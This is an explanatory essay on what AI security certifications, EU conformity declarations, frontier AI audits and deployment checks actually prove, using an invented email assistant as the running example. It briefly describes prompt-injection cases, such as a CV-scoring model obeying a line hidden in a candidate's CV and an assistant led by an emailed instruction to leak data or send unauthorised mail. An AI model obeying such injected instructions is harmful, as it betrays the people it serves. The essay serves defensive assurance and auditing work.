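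The evidence behind one certificate can also include another certificate. For one control in its audit guidelines for model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to review licences and contracts, assess whether technical safeguards are in place and, where applicable, examine SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports. This avoids duplicate work, but an auditor who relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate learns only as much about the filter as that certificate supports. The supplier of the email assistant might then display three badges that are all based on one audit of its management procedures.

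### AIUC-1 and its attack tests

AIUC-1 covers an identified AI agent and combines an audit with attacks on that agent. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements, on subjects from data privacy to catastrophic misuse. According to AIUC, outside auditors that it accredits assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. One of these auditors, Sensiba, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. A thorough review is good evidence that controls exist and run in the live system, and much better evidence than answers to a questionnaire.

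AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into things a company "should" do and things it "may" do. Under requirement B005, which covers real-time input filtering, a company "should" connect automated moderation tools that screen input before it reaches the model, but periodically measuring how well the filter performs is only a "may". Human approval of sensitive actions, under requirement D003, is also a "may", and AIUC calls it a supplemental control. The email assistant could therefore be certified even if its maker has never measured the filter's accuracy and the assistant sends email without asking anyone.

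Other requirements make up for some of this. B001 calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly, and its suggested methods include prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. D004 calls for third parties to test, at least every three months, whether the agent can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The supplier would show the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls, and an independent tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. For the email assistant, this would test the buyer's worry much better than anything the other schemes require.

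It is hard to say how demanding the tests are. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes "thousands of adversarial scenarios" drawn from real incidents. Sensiba refers to thousands of adversarial prompts, and ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds a certificate, to thousands of simulations. The most specific figure is more than 2,000 risk scenarios, from the software company UiPath's announcement of its own certification, as quoted in AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki. AIUC's published requirements set no minimum number of scenarios and leave open how many would concern prompt injection, since the testing also covers invented facts and offensive answers.

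The requirements set no pass mark either. Judging by the published standard, an agent that failed 40 of 2,000 scenarios and an agent that failed none could both hold a certificate. Buyers have to get the results from the audit report. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says that certified companies receive a report with the evaluation results and advises buyers to ask for it rather than rely on the badge.

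Suppliers also fix the problems that testing finds before they receive the certificate. Fin describes a technical evaluation that ends with vulnerabilities identified and mitigated. Schellman describes an earlier stage in which the AIUC team does a gap assessment with the supplier. These fixes benefit customers, but a good score on the same scenarios afterwards is weaker evidence, as it is for a filter tuned to its own test emails. A buyer should ask whether the last round of testing included new attacks, and whether the attackers changed their approach when an attack failed.

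Fin says the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided technical testing takes place at least every three months. AIUC's own documents also require quarterly tests and mention an annual reassessment. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants current information should request the latest retest. The standard also changes every quarter, so by the time a certificate expires, the version its holder passed may be three or four releases old.

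The certificate's scope may be narrower than the product name suggests. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. AIUC tells financial institutions that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled in their own environment. For example, if a customer connects the certified email assistant to its payroll system, the certification testing will not have covered that combination.

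### The schemes compared

The last column of the table refers to the four claims, from weakest to strongest: (1) the control exists, (2) it runs as intended, (3) it reduces successful attacks by a stated attacker, and (4) the vulnerability class is absent.

| Scheme | Object assessed | Who attests | Attacks part of the scheme? | Validity | What a pass can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | An AI system, against chosen requirements | The supplier or an outside firm, never OWASP | Depends on the requirement | No official certificate, so no set period | 1 and often 2, for each requirement checked |
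| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | An accredited certification body | No | Three years, with surveillance audits | None of the four for a particular control |
| SOC 2 Type I | A service provider's described controls | An accounting firm | No | One date | 1, if the report lists the control |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same controls over a period | An accounting firm | No | The period examined, often six to twelve months | 1 and 2 for that period, if the report lists the control |
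| STAR for AI Level 1 | An AI service, by questionnaire | The supplier | No | Depends on the date of the registry entry | A supplier's statement of 1 or 2, unchecked |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Depends on the audit route, plus the questionnaire | A third party for the audit | No | Depends on the audit route | What the underlying audit supports |
| AIUC-1 | An identified agent | AIUC, using an accredited auditor's evidence | Yes, at least quarterly | 12 months, with retests | 1 and 2; evidence towards 3 if the report gives the results |

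AIUC-1 provides only "evidence towards" claim 3 because its published requirements do not include repeating the attacks with the filter off. No scheme in the table can support claim 4.

### Reasons to ask for a certificate anyway

Certificates are most useful for finding missing controls. A supplier that has never thought about who can change the system prompt will have to when an auditor asks to see the access list. This helps even if nobody reads the certificate afterward, and it may help small suppliers without security staff the most. A published list of requirements also saves buyers from writing their own questionnaires and lets them compare suppliers' answers to the same question.

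An assessment also makes a supplier answerable for specific claims. A supplier that states in a dated public registry entry that its filter scans all attachments has said something that is either true or false, unlike one that says only "We take security seriously." A buyer can also write the claim into the contract and require the supplier to report changes. Otherwise, a buyer who discovers that the claim was wrong may have little recourse.

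The main argument against certificates is that people read a pass as a finding of safety, and sellers encourage them to. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* tells prospective clients that certification helps them show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". A test with no published pass mark cannot establish what is reliable enough, and the standard would in any case differ between an agent that books meeting rooms and one that pays invoices. AIUC is more accurate when it says that the institution using the system must judge whether the risk is acceptable. Fin, which also has an interest in selling agents, says plainly that the certificate is no guarantee.

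Nearly everyone quoted on either side of this question sells audits, certificates, insurance or AI agents, and they argue mainly from how the process should work. Comparing incidents at certified and uncertified suppliers would provide better evidence, but the results would be hard to interpret because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate.

### When the assessed company pays

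In most voluntary schemes, the supplier chooses and pays the assessor. Zeltser describes the effect on AIUC-1 and the older SOC 2: audit firms compete for repeat business, and some promise to be fast and easy, which can influence how closely an auditor looks at the evidence. Standards can slip without anyone lying, because an auditor who asks for one more log file than a rival would may lose the client.

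The closest precedent Zeltser gives is credit rating, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison does not show that any AI certificate is inflated, but the risk from similar incentives is a reason to ask a supplier whether it recently changed auditors and whether an earlier auditor declined to sign.

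AIUC has more roles than a rating agency. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who says this creates a conflict of interest at every step. ElevenLabs holds a certificate and is also a technical contributor to the standard. Such industry participation is common in standards work and brings in useful knowledge, but a buyer should know about it.

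AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Fortune (2025) also reported the argument that an insurer tracks what goes wrong and can require a company to take certain steps before certification. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay about developers of the most advanced models, shares the critics' concern but also favors insurance. It argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors have a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would risk their own capital when they assess risk.

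An insurer has a stronger incentive than an auditor to find weaknesses, because an auditor who misses one usually keeps the fee, whereas an insurer pays the claim. But an insurer can profit from insuring insecure agents as long as premiums exceed claims. Suppose it insures 1,000 agents, each with a 2% chance per year of causing a loss of $1 million. It can expect 20 claims a year, costing $20 million. At a premium of $30,000 per agent, it collects $30 million, which is $10 million more than it expects to pay in claims, even though about 20 customers a year suffer a serious incident. The insurer also has little reason to care about harm that the policy excludes or that exceeds its limit, or about losses it has passed on to another insurer. A buyer who wants to rely on the insurer's incentive should therefore ask to see the policy as well as the certificate, and check whether it covers losses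 caused by an assistant following a stranger's instructions.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warns that if a few assessors or test methods dominate, their mistakes can produce false confidence in many places at once. This warning applies to AIUC's own business. For example, if a set of test scenarios omits one kind of injected email, every agent certified with that set may be vulnerable to it. A buyer with certificates for two suppliers' agents should not count them as independent evidence if the same team ran the same attacks on both.

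## Reading a legal declaration of conformity or a required audit

Some laws require a supplier to make a formal statement about security, even if it takes part in no voluntary scheme. This statement carries more weight than a voluntary scheme's badge in one respect, because a supplier that signs a false statement can be fined or have to withdraw the product. But the statement covers only what the law requires, and security laws tend to use words such as "appropriate", which leave a lot to the judgment of the person applying them.

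### The security duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, places its heaviest product requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in the Act, such as biometrics, education or recruitment. The invented email assistant probably belongs to neither group. If so, its maker could truthfully write "EU AI Act compliant" on the product sheet without meeting the Act's security requirement for high-risk systems, because that requirement does not apply to the assistant.

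A system that scores CVs is different, because the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The recruiter in David C's example used such a system, and its model obeyed a line hidden in a candidate's CV. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is a third party trying to alter an output.

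Article 15 is much less clear about how resilient the system has to be. It sets no maximum attack success rate and describes no particular attacker. Suppose hidden instructions raise a candidate's score in 2 of every 100 attempts. The provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) might call this appropriate because a person reads every shortlisted CV. A regulator might reply that a candidate who sends differently worded versions to 50 employers has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The Act's wording allows both arguments. A buyer who is told that a system "conforms to Article 15" should therefore ask which attacks the provider tried, how many succeeded and why it considered that number acceptable.

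### Who checks and who signs

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. In the procedure called internal control, the provider does this without outside involvement. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that its design process matches the documentation. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, can demand further tests and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

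Recruitment systems go through internal control, as do most other uses on the Act's list. Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Medical devices containing AI follow the procedure in medical device law. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticise this reliance on older product laws because it sorts systems by risk without adequately considering the risks specific to AI. They also question whether some of the borrowed procedures suit AI systems.

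At the end of the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. It identifies the system, states that the system conforms to the Act and names any harmonised standards the provider used. The provider takes sole responsibility for the declaration and must keep it for ten years. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

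For the CV system, then, the declaration is self-attestation with legal consequences. A buyer could easily think an official had examined the product, especially since the provider also puts a CE mark on it. The declaration must name the notified body if one was involved, so if it names none, the provider assessed its own system.

The instructions for use are usually more informative than the declaration. Article 13 requires them to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and that customers can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The technical documentation is more detailed and must include test reports, but the provider only has to give it to the authorities, so a customer who wants it has to negotiate for it.

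A declaration can also go out of date. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Replacing the model behind the CV system could well qualify, but the provider itself judges whether the replacement changes anything important.

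### What a presumption of conformity settles

Providers can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them.

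Without a harmonised standard, the provider of the CV system has to explain why the measures it chose are adequate. If a standard exists and the provider shows that it followed it, an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. This presumption of conformity, like the presumption of innocence, determines who must prove the case and is not itself evidence that the measures are adequate.

Suppose a future standard requires tests with 20 kinds of hidden instruction, and the CV system passes them all. A journalist then finds a 21st kind that puts any candidate at the top of the list. Because the provider followed the standard, it may have a good defense against the charge that it neglected its duties. But the attack still works, and an authority can use the journalist's demonstration as evidence that the system is not resilient.

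A system can conform to the AI Act and still have dangerous weaknesses, and the Act explicitly provides for this. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to act.

The presumption is still useful because it gives a small company a definite list of things to do instead of the word "appropriate", and gives authorities in 27 countries a common starting point.

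In 2026 nobody can rely on a presumption of conformity for a high-risk AI system's cybersecurity unless the Commission has listed a suitable standard in the Official Journal. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting one as prEN 18282. In May, *A world first* (2026), an article from ETSI, another European standards body, described CEN and CENELEC's joint committee as responsible for standards that "will underpin the EU AI Act". The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives non-binding advice for the period before harmonised standards are approved. A supplier that claims a presumption of conformity should be able to give the standard's Official Journal reference, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace that reference.

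The duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new dates. A provider may deserve credit for declaring conformity with Article 15 before it is required to, but an early declaration gives a buyer less legal protection.

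### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers software and hardware products whether or not they contain AI. It would cover the email assistant if customers install it as an application or a plug-in, but probably not if it is purely a web service. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027, including the requirement that products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies.

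The word "known" limits this statement to what the manufacturer knew on a certain date, so it doesn't promise that there are no weaknesses. A company that barely looked can make the same statement as one that searched for months and found nothing, so a buyer still has to ask how likely the search was to find a flaw.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". The Act does not define "known", so the word can be read in several ways.

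On the narrowest reading, a vulnerability is known once it has an entry in a public database such as the CVE list. Some prompt injections have entries, such as CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft published in June 2025 for its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could extract private data from the assistant by sending an email. Microsoft fixed that flaw, so the entry no longer counts against the current product. However, the cause that David C describes, the lack of any boundary between instructions and data, has no entry that a fix could close.

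"Known" vulnerabilities must at least include those the manufacturer knows about. If only listed ones counted, a manufacturer could sell a product with a flaw that its own testers had found the week before, provided they told nobody. It is hard to believe that legislators meant to allow this or that a court would accept it. If one of the supplier's 300 test emails had made the assistant send an unauthorised message, the supplier would have known of an exploitable vulnerability even though no database listed it.

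A manufacturer might then avoid testing so that it doesn't learn of vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act discourages this by also requiring manufacturers to assess the product's security risks, exercise due diligence when they use other companies' components, and test and review the product regularly. According to its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), a risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should also consider AI-specific attacks. A manufacturer that avoided testing could therefore comply with the wording on known vulnerabilities and still break the law.

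The hardest case is a supplier that tested honestly and found no email that worked as an attack, but knows, like everyone in the field, that LLMs can follow injected instructions. One can argue that this is general knowledge about a technology, whereas the legal definition concerns a flaw in a product. If general knowledge counted, nobody could lawfully sell a product containing an LLM, and legislators who wrote rules for AI products can hardly have intended that. The counterargument is that the definition includes a "susceptibility", and the supplier knows that the model in this product is susceptible.

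The word "exploitable" may resolve this problem. If a person must approve every message, an attacker who wants to send email in the company's name may gain nothing practical from confusing the model. If the assistant can write to anyone without approval, the supplier has good reason to think that some malicious email will work, even though it cannot say which one. Treating the first product as lawful and the second as doubtful would give suppliers a reason to restrict what the model can do. This is only a plausible reading, and no court will have applied the duty before it takes effect. A supplier that relies on a narrower reading should say so, perhaps by writing, "We found no working attack in these tests, and we know that the underlying model can follow injected instructions."

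The two EU laws overlap for high-risk AI. A high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration shows that it achieves the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. A buyer may therefore receive a single declaration under both laws, based on one assessment.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are further along than those for the AI Act's security duty, at least for some product types. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI launched the approval process for 17 of them in August. Harmonised standards are normally voluntary, and a manufacturer may show conformity in another way, although the article's summary describes these as standards that vendors "will have to meet".

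### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI has also published a standard specifically for AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". This cannot sensibly mean that a system must repel every attack, because provision 5.1.3-4 acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. EN 304 223 does not specify which attacks a system must repel or how often.

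EN 304 223 is similarly unspecific about testing. It requires developers to test every system they release as part of a security assessment, but does not set the number or type of attacks. It recommends, but does not require, independent testers and retesting after a major update. The supplier of the email assistant could run its 300 emails in-house and cite them as its security test.

Two other requirements would probably help the buyer more. Under provision 5.1.2-6, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. If customers use the assistant only to draft replies, the supplier would have trouble justifying the assistant's permission to send them. Under provision 5.1.3-2, developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. A supplier that claims conformity and advertises unqualified "prompt-injection protection"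 should therefore have a document explaining which threats remain unresolved, and a buyer can ask for it.

EN 304 223 refers readers to a companion, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against its provisions. The reference has no date or version number. A notice from the trade association techUK on WiredGov in January 2026 described TS 104 216 as still in development, and ETSI's article in May mentioned an implementation guide but not this specification. No published edition had turned up by early October, but ETSI may have released one without much notice, so its catalogue is worth checking. Without an agreed method, two assessors can demand quite different evidence for the word "withstand", so anyone who claims conformity should name the method used.

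The similarly numbered TS 104 008 adds to the confusion. ETSI (2026) launched it in January as a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment of AI systems. It covers how to keep an assessment current when a system changes, but it is not the missing guide to EN 304 223.

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. ETSI presents it as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and ETSI (2025) separately compares ETSI's work plan with the Act. Such a comparison can help a company organise its evidence, but following a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the standard is listed in the Official Journal.

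### What auditors of frontier developers must conclude

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a set of rules for companies that train the most powerful models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of these companies. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later.

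The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, which preceded the final version, explains the audit in detail. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

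The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, describe material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. These requirements don't oblige the auditor to conclude that a model resists attack or that a safeguard works. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test a filter against 500 attacks before each release and to have a named executive review the results. If the developer runs the tests and the executive signs the review, an auditor could find substantial compliance even if 100 of the attacks got through, unless the framework limits how many may succeed.

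The audit can still uncover facts a buyer would want to know, such as that a promised test never took place. The bill also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. These safeguards are better than those in most voluntary schemes, though the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The bill calls for generally accepted auditing standards but does not specify whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance.

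Law firms describe the audit required by the enacted law differently. DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks, as the engrossed bill does, while Skadden describes it as covering the Act's obligations. Readers of the first reports will therefore need to check which duties the auditor examined. Either way, a report about catastrophic risk will do little to show whether the email assistant can leak an invoice.

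In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California has since enacted SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Californian bills can change substantially before enactment, so these early versions don't establish what an auditor must now conclude. Anyone presented with an audit "under SB 813" should check the chaptered text, the official version of the enacted law, for the exact finding it requires. A supplier's use of a state-registered auditor is evidence about the auditor but doesn't show what the audit covered.

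On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so customers learn very little from a signatory's announcement that it has appointed an external auditor until it also publishes the question it gave the auditor and the auditor's answer. The question might be only whether internal controls operate, not whether safeguards stop attacks.

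### How much access a stronger conclusion needs

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

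| Level | What the auditor works from | What the conclusion can cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
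| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | A fuller range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that does not depend on the company's honesty | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Only AAL-1 is therefore established practice today. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, and want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. They propose giving auditors access in proportion to the level sought. This access includes model internals, training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

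For the email assistant, an AAL-1 auditor might receive the supplier's test results and try some attacks on a copy of the product. The auditor could report how that copy behaved, but would have to trust the supplier that customers use the same version and that the results include every test. An auditor with AAL-2 access could read internal messages about the tests and ask the engineers whether they had left any out. At AAL-4, the auditor could be sure that the supplier had concealed nothing important. Even then, an email that nobody had tried might defeat the filter without the supplier knowing it could.

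The Illinois bill gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But the developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises, and how much auditors see will depend heavily on what they and the developer consider necessary.

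Some of the people behind the proposal have an interest in its success. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to frontier AI auditing, and two of his many co-authors work at AIUC. No law discussed here requires an auditor to state one of the proposed levels, but a buyer can still ask any auditor how much of the conclusion depends on taking the company's word, which is the question behind the levels.

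Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. The Illinois audit is annual, so for most of a year the latest report could describe a model that has since been replaced.

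## Checking that the control is present and running in the deployed system

Reports and certificates go out of date, so a reviewer also needs evidence from the system that customers use today. For the email assistant, this means checking that the filter is installed, that it is on for every customer, and that every email and attachment goes through it. These checks often find simple faults, such as a filter that somebody switched off and forgot to turn back on.

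### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing security controls, gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. Assessors examine things such as documents, settings and people's activities, and The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5* paraphrases "examine" as reviewing, inspecting, observing, studying or analysing. Assessors interview people to understand the system, clear up a point or obtain evidence. *800-53a*, a set of online notes that reproduces NIST's definitions, describes testing as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

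An assessor of the email filter could examine its settings, interview the engineer who maintains it and send it an email containing an injected instruction. The interview is useful even though people forget things and have reasons to put their work in a good light. An engineer might mention that support staff turn the filter off when a customer complains about missing mail, which no document would reveal, and the assessor can then check whether this happens.

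NIST describes the effort behind each assessment method by its depth, meaning how rigorous and detailed the work is, and its coverage, meaning how much of the system the work includes. Depth and coverage can each be basic, focused or comprehensive. For basic coverage, NIST expects a representative sample of the things being assessed, chosen by type and by number within each type.

Suppose the supplier runs 40 separate installations of the assistant, one per customer, and the filter is off in four of them. An assessor who reads the settings of five installations, picked at random, has a 57% chance of missing all four. A short script could read the same setting in all 40, probably in less time than checking five by hand. This check has comprehensive coverage but little depth, because the setting doesn't show whether a filter that is "on" scans attachments. Another assessor might spend two days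 following a single attachment through the code of one installation, which would show in detail how that installation handles attachments but leave the other 39 unchecked. "We assessed the filter and found it operating" could describe either piece of work, so the finding should state how many installations the assessor checked and how closely.

Sampling by type matters because each route into the model needs its own tests. SC Media observes that testers often try only direct user prompts. Two hundred test emails without attachments, for example, cover only one type.

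### NIST's planned overlays for AI systems

SP 800-53A explains how to check a control but not which controls an LLM application should have. NIST's general control catalogue, SP 800-53, was not designed around LLMs, so NIST is preparing overlays that adapt it to particular kinds of AI system. It published a concept paper on the overlays in August 2025 and aimed at the time to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October.

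In January 2026, NIST published *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of two planned documents. One is an overview of the method, and the other covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies rather than writing text. NIST asked for comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for the initial public draft. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October, the outline was still the latest document listed.

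The update did change the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep the old name, so a buyer may see both. Two of the project's five proposed use cases, LLM assistants and single agents, would fit the email assistant, but the page offers no draft overlay for either. A supplier that claims in October 2026 to conform to "NIST's AI overlays" is therefore claiming to conform to something NIST hasn't written yet. The supplier could more usefully list the SP 800-53 controls it has adopted and say how it checked each one.

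The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (June 2026) gives detailed instructions for auditing LLM applications. It tells auditors, for example, to interview engineering leads about which models and plug-ins an application uses, to ask for sample records such as adversarial test logs, and to check that runtime settings, including prompt-injection guards, are secure and consistent.

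### What each kind of evidence shows

The table ranks the kinds of evidence a supplier can send to show that its filter is running, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The supplier decided to have a filter | Nobody may have built it |
| Screenshot | A settings page showed the filter as on at some moment | The picture may come from a test system or predate a change |
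| Code | What the filter does when the application calls it | Customers may run another version, or a setting may disable the call |
| Configuration export | The settings of a named installation at a stated time | The software may ignore a setting, or someone may change it an hour later |
| Logs from live traffic | The filter acted on real emails over a period | Emails that bypass the filter leave no entry in its log |
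| A blocked test request | The live system stopped this email on this route | Something other than the filter may have stopped it |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. Code is better than a configuration export for showing that the control exists and what it does, but the export is better for showing that a particular customer has it turned on. A reviewer needs both, plus some proof that the code matches the version in the export.

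Logs are much more useful when the reviewer compares them with a count from another source. If the mail server delivered 12,000 emails to the assistant on Monday and the filter's log has 9,000 entries, then 3,000 emails may have bypassed the filter. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to look for logs that record the deployed software version and each use of the model. Such logs would help the reviewer find out whether the missing emails have something in common. It also suggests tracking how many prompts the application rejects. A month without rejections could mean that the filter is off, or that no prompts needed to be rejected.

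A blocked test request is the most direct evidence that a control is operating, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a reviewer emails the assistant a hidden instruction to write to an address the reviewer controls, and nothing arrives. The filter being tested may have caught the email, but a spam filter may have deleted it first, the model may have ignored the instruction, or outgoing mail may be down. The reviewer can check whether the filter caught it by putting a unique code word in the email and searching the filter's log for it. An ordinary email sent at the same time should get through. If it doesn't, the system is blocking everything or is broken. The reviewer then repeats the test with the instruction in an attachment.

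Where a block happens can matter as much as whether it happens. Suppose an assistant answers employees' questions from company documents and should never show salary files to junior staff. A tester logs in as a junior employee and asks for the director's salary, and the assistant declines. The permission control has still failed if the retrieval software had already passed the salary file to the model, because only the model's refusal kept the figure private. SC Media therefore recommends confirming that the block happens before the content reaches the model. It also recommends checking the permissions themselves first, because software that enforces permissions correctly will still release the file if somebody has given junior staff access to it.

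### One requirement from start to finish

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 of OWASP's AI security standard reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A credential is a secret, such as a digital key, that an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one.

For the email assistant, a reviewer could proceed as follows:

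1. List the credentials. The mail server, the document store and the customer database each have a record of what they accept from the assistant. These records are better than the supplier's own list, which may omit a credential that everyone has forgotten.
2. Find the schedule. It should give an interval, such as 30 days, and cover every credential on the list.
3. Examine the software that replaces the credentials, and check that its settings match the schedule.
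4. Interview the engineer responsible. Useful questions are what happens when a replacement fails overnight, and whether anyone keeps an emergency credential that never changes.
5. Examine the records of past replacements. A 30-day schedule should have produced about six in the last six months.
6. Test the result. After the next replacement, and with the supplier's permission, the reviewer presents the old credential to the mail server, which should refuse it.

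Suppose the credentials for the mail server and the customer database both changed on schedule, on 1 June, 1 July, 31 July, 30 August and 29 September. The credential for the document store dates from 12 March, because an engineer created it by hand for a trial and never added it to the schedule. The assistant fails the requirement because of that one credential.

The assistant would also fail if the policy said only that credentials rotate "regularly", if staff replaced them only when they remembered, or if the software gave a credential a new label and expiry date but left the secret unchanged. A reviewer should probably also fail the assistant if an old credential still works after its replacement, because rotation does little good if a thief can keep using the old key. This case is harder because the requirement mentions only rotation, and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines list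 rotation and revocation (cancelling a credential) separately, so a supplier could argue that issuing new credentials on time is enough. At the very least, the reviewer should report that the old credential still works.

The requirement doesn't set a maximum interval between credential replacements either. Replacing them once every five years would satisfy its wording, so a reviewer who records a "pass" also needs to record the interval. OWASP's Research Wiki, a companion to the standard, has audit steps for each requirement and notes on gaps, which a reviewer can compare with the steps above.

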